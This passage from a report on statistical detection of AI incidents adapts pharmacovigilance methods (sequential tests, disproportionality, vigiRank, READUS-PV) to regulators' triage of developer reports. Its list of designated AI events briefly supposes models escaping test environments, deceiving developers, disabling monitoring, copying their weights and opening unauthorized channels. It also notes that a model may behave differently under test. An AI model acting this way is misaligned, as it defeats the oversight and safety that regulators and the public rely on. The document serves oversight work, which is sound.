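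The tests can still run on such filings. The table below shows how many reports of event X the regulator would need before a test flags C, with α still at 0.1, five developers and C accounting for 15% of use. In the columns where C files half the reports, its reports alternate with the other developers'.

| Test | C files every report, β = 2 | C files half, β = 2 | C files half, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
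| Asymptotic Z-test, minimum wait of 25 | 25 | About 85 | 25 |
| Finite-sample Z-test | 8 | About 100 | About 30 |
| Betting test | 9 | About 80 | About 23 |

When C files every report, the published limit on bets explains most of the delay. With β at 2, each report from C multiplies the money by at most 1.7, and a flag requires 5 / 0.1 = 50 units. Seven reports bring the money to at most 41 units and eight to at most 70, so no bet within the limit can flag C before its eighth report. The published rule also starts with a bet of zero, so the first report leaves the money unchanged and the flag comes at the ninth.

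Larger bets would still be valid as long as the money could not fall below zero, which here allows λ up to 3.3. A constant bet of 2 would flag C after five reports in a row, but a single report from anyone else would reduce the money by 60%. For a developer that files half the reports, the best constant bet is 0.95, so raising the limit would not help.

C does file half the reports in the running data, but at the earlier pace of 20 reports a year, only about three a year concern event X. At that rate, the betting test would take 24 years to flag C with β at 2 and about seven years with β at 1. If the ten reports received so far had alternated, the regulator would now hold 0.65 units with β at 2 and 3.7 with β at 1, far below the required 50. The binomial test gave stronger evidence from the same ten reports because it allowed only one look at the data and tested for a share above 15% rather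 than 30%.

Using shares also brings back some problems that usage data could solve. A developer with half of all use cannot be flagged at β = 2, because its share of reports cannot exceed 100%. Shares miss a rise common to all developers, and each developer's result depends on whether the others report. If A, with 40% of the use, had not filed its two reports, C would have five of the eight remaining reports and its binomial p-value would fall from 0.0099 to 0.0029.

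The simple form of the tests also assumes that reports are independent, so a cluster of reports from one faulty release can make the evidence grow quickly even though there is only one problem. Dai and colleagues say that analysts can relax this assumption, but a regulator would still do well to merge related incidents before testing.

### Sequential tests in vaccine surveillance

Vaccine safety agencies usually compare the number of cases with a historical rate. Their most common method is the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). When the observed count O is above the expected count E, its Poisson version calculates

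O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

and raises a signal when the result passes a threshold set for the whole period of surveillance. Suppose past experience implied 1.5 reports of event X from C. Five reports would give 5 × ln(3.33) − 3.5 = 2.5. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 2.9 if the regulator plans to stop when the expected count reaches 1, and higher if it plans to watch for longer. C would therefore fall short. A sixth report would raise the result to 3.8, enough for a signal unless the regulator planned to watch for a very long time.

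Because the baseline comes from the past, this test can detect a rise that affects every developer. It also puts no ceiling on a dominant developer's result. An AI regulator would first need a few years of reports and usage data to establish a baseline, and new capabilities could make that history out of date. For now, the regulator could use a rate it considers acceptable, such as the one report per million hours above.

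*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviews 18 studies that repeatedly tested vaccine data. Of these, 61% used a version of MaxSPRT, and most tested weekly. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* tested 15 health outcomes in American children every month, using historical rates adjusted for delays in processing insurance claims. The paper describes the comparison as rapid screening with limited control of confounding. Usage of a developer's AI systems can change faster than a vaccinated population does, so this limitation is probably more serious for AI.

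These agencies use health records or insurance claims, which include illnesses that nobody suspected the vaccine of causing. AI regulators have only reports, so the closer match may be *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024), which repeatedly tests drugs in a database of side-effect reports. Its method limits the expected proportion of flags that are false. For each drug, it tests whether amnesia makes up an unusual share of reports. It therefore needs no usage data, but it has the weaknesses of comparing shares.

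Sequential tests also assume that old data stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the anchoring assumption. AI incident counts could easily break it, since a regulator may later merge duplicates or reclassify a report as a different type of event. The regulator can reduce the problem by adding each report to the test only after checking it.

### Developers that look harder

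Usage data don't correct for differences in how diligently developers detect and report incidents. Suppose C detects and reports 85% of its agents' intrusions, while the other developers detect and report 15%. If all their agents were equally safe, C would still file half of the reports despite having only 15% of the usage, as in the invented data. A developer that monitored nothing would file no reports, so the tests would never flag it.

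The β/b bound shows how much developers can differ in diligence before a result no longer holds. If C's report-to-incidence ratio is up to twice the overall one, a flag at β = 2 shows only that C's risk is at least average. To conclude that the risk is at least twice the average, the regulator would need a flag at β = 4. Since C has 15% of the use, it would have to file more than 60% of the reports in the long run to be flagged at that level. The regulator should therefore choose b first, from what it knows about the developers' monitoring, and then calculate β.

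Dai and colleagues tested this on American mortgage data. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy level of debt, and simulated which rejected applicants would complain. With β at 1.6, when healthy applicants complained most, the asymptotic Z-test flagged a group after an average of 886 complaints, and that group's true relative risk averaged 1.68. When healthy applicants complained least, which made the reports less reliable, the test flagged a group after an average of only 271 complaints, but that group had suffered almost no extra harm, with an average relative risk of 1.05. One group's report-to-incidence ratio was then 2.7 times the overall ratio, so the bound guaranteed a relative risk of only 0.6.

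Vaccine researchers had a similar problem even with medical records. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of sequential testing in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what researchers expected from earlier studies. The recorded seizure rate had been changing over time, most likely because data collection had improved. AI developers are also improving their monitoring, and a company that installs a better detector will look more dangerous in the following months.

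*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) treats repeated testing and systematic error as separate problems and corrects for both. It uses empirical calibration, which measures how often a method finds an effect where none should exist and adjusts the results accordingly. To use this method, an AI regulator would need a set of events that are equally likely with every developer's models. With five developers and a few dozen reports, its estimate of the error would be very imprecise.

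Measuring diligence directly may be more practical. A regulator could stage harmless intrusions in each developer's systems and count how many the developer detects and reports. If C reported 17 of 20, the 95% interval for its reporting rate would be 62% to 97%, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish C from a developer that reported three of 20.

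## Deciding what to investigate and how to report the result

A conventional statistical threshold for a ratio or probability is not enough to decide whether a regulator should open an inquiry, because it does not account for the severity of the event or the cost of the inquiry. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of AI incident information among the design choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

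### When an inquiry is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a signal is real, H the harm an inquiry would avert if it is, and K the cost of the inquiry. An inquiry is worthwhile when

p × H > K

so the break-even probability is K/H. H includes only harm that the inquiry itself could prevent. If the developer has already withdrawn the faulty model, H may be close to zero however serious the incident was.

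A p-value is not p, because it gives the chance of such a count when nothing is wrong. A simple way to estimate p is to compare two possibilities, a true ratio of 1 and a true ratio of r. With O reports against an expected E, the count multiplies the odds of the second possibility by

r^O × e^(−(r − 1)E)

For developer C and event X, with r at 3, this is 3⁵ × e^(−3), or 12.1. A regulator that gave C a 5% chance of having a threefold problem before seeing the counts should now give it 39%. A starting chance of 2% would rise to 20%, and one of 10% would rise to 57%.

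Suppose C also files one report of an agent shutting down a hospital's computer systems, and the expected number of such reports is 0.15. The sums of money below are invented.

| | Event X | Hospital shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| C's reports (expected) | 5 (1.5) | 1 (0.15) |
| IC signal | No, narrowly | Impossible with one report |
| Probability that the signal is real | 39% | 10% |
| Harm averted if it is real | $400,000 | $20 million |
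| Probability × harm | $156,000 | $2.1 million |
| Cost of an inquiry | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Break-even probability | 50% | 1% |

For the hospital shutdown, the expected benefit of an inquiry is ten times its cost, even though there is only a single report, which no usual rule would flag. An inquiry would still be justified if there were an even chance that C's report reflected only better monitoring. The 10% is probably too low, because it is the chance that C is three times worse than average, and an inquiry could also prevent a repeat of a fault that every developer shares. Requiring a 97.5% probability would make sense only if an inquiry cost nearly as much as the harm it could avert.

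Event X does not yet justify a full inquiry, but the regulator can first take the cheaper step of reading C's five reports. Suppose this costs $2,000 and may reveal that the intrusions share one flaw. If the chance of finding a shared flaw is 70% when the signal is real and 10% when it isn't, the regulator will find one in a third of cases. Finding one would raise the probability that the signal is real to 82%, enough to justify the inquiry. The option of reading the reports first is worth about $42,000 on average.

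Publicly naming a developer requires more certainty. If a false accusation would do F dollars of damage, the break-even probability becomes (K + F) / (H + F). When F is $1 million, this probability rises from 50% to 86% for event X, and from 1% to about 6% for the hospital shutdown. It is therefore usually better to start with a confidential inquiry.

### How drug regulators handle sparse data

Drug agencies already act on far weaker evidence than their statistical thresholds suggest, at least for serious events. A single report of one of the European Medicines Agency's designated medical events is enough to prompt a case review. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes these events as rare, unpredictable and largely attributable to drugs. Researchers also use the agency's lists to rank statistical results. For example,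 *Adverse events of givosiran in the treatment of acute hepatic porphyria* scored each result on clinical relevance (using the lists), share of the drug's reports, proportion of fatal cases and agreement among four disproportionality measures. An AI regulator should give little weight to agreement among the measures, because they are all calculated from the same few reports and are not independent evidence.

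In the case review, called causality assessment, the reviewer checks whether the reaction began at a plausible time after the patient took the drug and whether another drug or an illness could explain it. The reviewer also checks whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and came back when the patient resumed it (rechallenge).

Details in individual reports helped convince reviewers of a link between montelukast and sensitivity to light that the counts did not show. According to Fusaroli and colleagues, montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of the 16 cases. The reaction went away in four patients who stopped taking it and returned in two of them when they started again, but a count gives those two reports the same weight as one that says only "rash".

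### vigiRank

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has tried to build some of this judgment into its statistical screening. Since 2014 it has ranked drug-event pairs by vigiRank, a score that combines disproportionality with four other features:

- the number of nearly complete reports;
- the number received in the last three years;
- the number that include a written account of the case;
- the number of countries where the pair is reported more than expected.

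*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a score whose weights come from a logistic regression. The score is an estimated probability between 0.011 and 0.34. A pair with only disproportionality in its favor scores 0.023. The paper's fictional example, a disproportionate pair with eight reports from several countries, some of them recent, complete and with narratives, scores 0.19.

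Researchers compared the first real use of vigiRank, in May 2014, with the centre's earlier screening, which sent a drug-reaction pair for assessment when its IC025 first rose above zero. Both groups consisted of serious reactions to new drugs. Each pair had at most 30 reports, which came from at least two countries. A signal here is a finding that the centre decided to send to its member countries.

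| | vigiRank, 2014 | Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs assessed | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent to experts for in-depth review | 18 (9.3%) | 215 (14%) |
| Signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Signals as a share of in-depth reviews | 33% | 9% |

vigiRank's yield was more than two and a half times as high, and the difference was statistically significant. But with only six signals, the 95% interval for its 3.1% runs from about 1.1% to 6.6%. The staff and working methods had also changed between the two periods. Caster and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the changes should mainly affect which pairs go to in-depth review, whereas the gain came from what the experts then concluded. Part of the gain could come from the way the centre used each method, since it worked down from the top of the vigiRank list but looked at every pair that newly passed the IC threshold.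 The study did not measure how many real problems either method missed. The researchers, who work at the centre that developed vigiRank, call for independent verification.

Researchers later used vigiRank to look for safety concerns with children's medicines. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* reports that three of the concerns they found were then added to product labels.

The 1.2% figure is also useful to an AI regulator. The centre's staff looked at more than 80 pairs for each signal they found, which is sensible because a first look takes little work.

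An AI regulator could not copy the score, because estimating its weights requires a collection of past signals, and AI regulators have none. Geographic spread is also less informative when one company files every report about the same model in every country. The number of independent sources, such as the developer, the victim and outside researchers, would be a better measure. With 60 reports, the reviewer would not need to rank anything but could still record these features for each case.

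### A list of designated AI events

An AI list should contain events that are potentially severe, rarely happen without a fault in an AI system or its safeguards, and are uncommon enough for staff to review every one. Candidates include:

- an agent leaves its test environment or breaks into an outside system;
- a model deceives its developer or disables the monitoring meant to control it;
- a model copies its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control;
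- agents set up a channel to communicate that nobody authorized;
- an agent disrupts a hospital, a power grid or other critical infrastructure.

The definitions should describe what the system did rather than how much damage followed. The Hugging Face hack caused no deaths and fell outside California's mandatory reporting, but it would meet the first definition.

Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot is a harder case, because suicide has many other causes. It could still belong on the list, since a record of the conversation often survives and a reviewer can read what the chatbot wrote. Discrimination is a poor candidate because one rejected job applicant's report rarely shows whether a system treats a whole group worse. Finding that out requires counting outcomes across many applicants.

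A list will lead to more reviews of a company that reports every near miss than of one that reports nothing, so the first review should be quick and carry no penalty.

### What one detailed report can establish

A single report provides almost no statistical evidence, but it can show that a failure is possible, how it happened and which safeguard did not work. An AI developer that has kept the model version, the logs and a copy of the environment can also run the same task again many times, whereas doctors can rarely repeat a dangerous reaction on purpose.

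Suppose the agent repeats an intrusion in 6 of 100 runs with a safeguard off and in none of 100 with it on. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03, so the regulator would have fair statistical evidence about the safeguard from a single incident. This is the equivalent of dechallenge and rechallenge. The reruns are an imperfect test, because outside websites change and a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers also have to preserve the material needed for the reruns, and a regulator could require this in its first letter after a report.

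Neither the report nor the reruns show how often the failure happens in ordinary use, or whether C's agents are worse than A's. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) draws the same distinction for medicines. In case assessment, reviewers judge whether the drug harmed a particular patient, while in disproportionality analysis they look for a pattern across many reports.

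### Hindsight and uneven treatment

Case review without statistics is prone to bias. A reviewer who knows that an agent broke into a hospital will find warning signs that nobody could have been expected to notice beforehand. A reviewer who already distrusts C may see negligence in facts that would look like bad luck if they came from A. Developers that write fuller reports give reviewers more to criticize. There is no gold standard for causality assessment that could settle disputes over these judgments, and a company under inquiry could reasonably ask why its competitor is not being investigated.

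Statistics remove less of this problem than they seem to. Someone still has to set up the table, and those choices can create or cancel C's flag. The better remedy is to put rules around the judgment. A designated event list written in advance triggers a review for every developer alike. Two reviewers can answer the same written questions separately, from reports with the developers' names removed. They should also read the other developers' five reports of event X alongside C's five, since a flaw that appears in all ten is not particular to C. (With five companies, a reviewer will sometimes guess who filed a report.)

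Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2018) describe this kind of review at Lareb, the Dutch centre, in *A prediction model‐based algorithm for computer‐assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions*. Trained assessors read incoming reports one by one and brought possible signals to a weekly scientific meeting, with written criteria for which reports to bring. The researchers developed a statistical model to support this screening. An AI regulator could likewise use its counts to check its reviewers, by recording how often reviews of each developer lead to an inquiry. The objection is a good reason not to rely on unstructured reading, but it does not justify ignoring a detailed report because the count is low.

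### A procedure for the analyst

Routine disproportionality studies usually have no protocol written in advance and no statistical power calculation, according to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). The first two steps below supply both.

1. Fix the rows, events, comparator, priors and thresholds before opening the counts. Each event needs a narrow and a broad definition, because either can hide a problem. Fusaroli and colleagues found no signal for "respiratory tract infection" with the leukemia therapy tisagenlecleucel (3 reports, 2 expected), but a clear one after adding related infections (109 against 83). For nerve damage with the drug efalizumab, the broad group showed no signal (23 against 16) and a narrower diagnosis did (10 against 2).

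2. Check whether a signal is attainable. In the invented table, A would need to file all ten reports of event X to produce an IC signal, so the absence of one says little about A.

3. Merge duplicates and run the analysis. Calculate the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) with its interval and the IC, stratify by jurisdiction if there are several, and calculate rates if usage data exist.

4. Repeat the analysis without each report and without each developer. If the analyst leaves out each of the 60 reports in turn, C's PRR stays between 5.1 and 6.9 and meets the Evans criteria every time. The IC flags C in nine of the 60 repeats and in none of those that leave out a competitor. The PRR result does not hang on any one report, but the IC result does.

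5. Review the cases. Read every report of a designated event whatever the statistics show, and read the reports behind any flag together with comparable reports from other developers.

6. Compare p × H with K, decide, and publish the result with its uncertainty, including results that found nothing.

The reviewer in step 5 should look for errors that statistics alone may miss. For example, Fusaroli and colleagues found 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema for the drug lanadelumab, where 0.6 would be expected. The excess arose because doctors prescribe the drug only for that disease, and the reports list the disease as a side effect. A company that sells agents for authorized security testing could have a similar excess of "break-ins" if reports list the tests as incidents.

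Something else involved in the incident may also be responsible. The blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide has more reports of cough than expected (512 against 455), but patients often take it with ACE inhibitors, which cause coughing. Without the reports that mention ACE inhibitors, the excess disappears (322 against 331). Similarly, C's model may often run inside another company's agent software, and the flaw may be in that software.

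Reporting laws accept only serious incidents, which can also hide a signal. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and it has 359 reports of heart failure where 152 would be expected. When only serious reports are counted, it has 261 where 291 would be expected. Its patients are so ill that many of their other reports are serious too, which dilutes the heart failure reports. If C's agents work mainly in hospitals, most of their mistakes may qualify as serious, and the share that involves intrusions will look smaller than it should, which an analyst who sees only the serious reports cannot correct.

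### What to disclose

READUS-PV is a guideline for reporting disproportionality analyses. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes how 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators agreed on its 32 recommendations in 14 items, plus 12 recommendations for abstracts. A guideline seemed necessary because over 75% of published studies left out details readers would need to understand or repeat them, and more than two-thirds overinterpreted their results.

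The companion paper, *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), explains each item. The main items apply to AI incidents with little change.

| READUS-PV asks for | For developer C and event X |
|---|---|
| Database, coverage and extraction date | The law that required the reports, the period, and the total of 60 reports from five developers |
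| Duplicates, exclusions and the number left at each stage | Filings received, filings merged and incidents counted |
| Any grouping of products or events, with reasons | One row per developer; the written definition of event X |
| Comparator, measure and threshold | The other four developers; PRR with the Evans criteria, and IC025 above 0 |
| Full counts, expected count and intervals | 5, 4, 5 and 46; 1.5 expected; PRR 5.67 (2.05 to 15.7) |
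| Sensitivity analyses | Results without each report and developer, and with other priors |
| Case review, including missing information | How many of the five reports give the model version and the cause |
| Funding, conflicts of interest, code and protocol | Any ties between the analysts and C or its competitors |

The guideline covers how to report a study, not how to conduct one, so following it does not make an analysis sound. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, add that whether it reduces false positives remains speculative without tests on real studies. An AI regulator still has a strong case for using it, because disclosing a table of four numbers takes almost no effort and lets the developer check the arithmetic.

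### Which claims to avoid

The guideline calls the statistical result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and reserves "safety signal" for a conclusion that still holds after the analyst has considered the cases and other evidence. It also warns against titles that mention an "increased risk".

The regulator should therefore not say that C's agents cause more intrusions or that C is the least safe of the five developers. READUS-PV also discourages treating a missing signal as an absence of risk or a low ratio as protection, so E should not advertise its zero reports of event X. A fair public statement, with C's name withheld until the case review is complete, would be:

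> Unauthorized access made up five of one developer's nine reports and five of the other developers' 51. The first share is 5.7 times the second, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 16. Only one of our two statistical tests flagged this difference, and two fewer reports would have removed the flag. The difference may reflect how developers detect and report incidents, and it does not measure how often their systems cause harm. We are reading all ten reports before deciding whether to open an inquiry.
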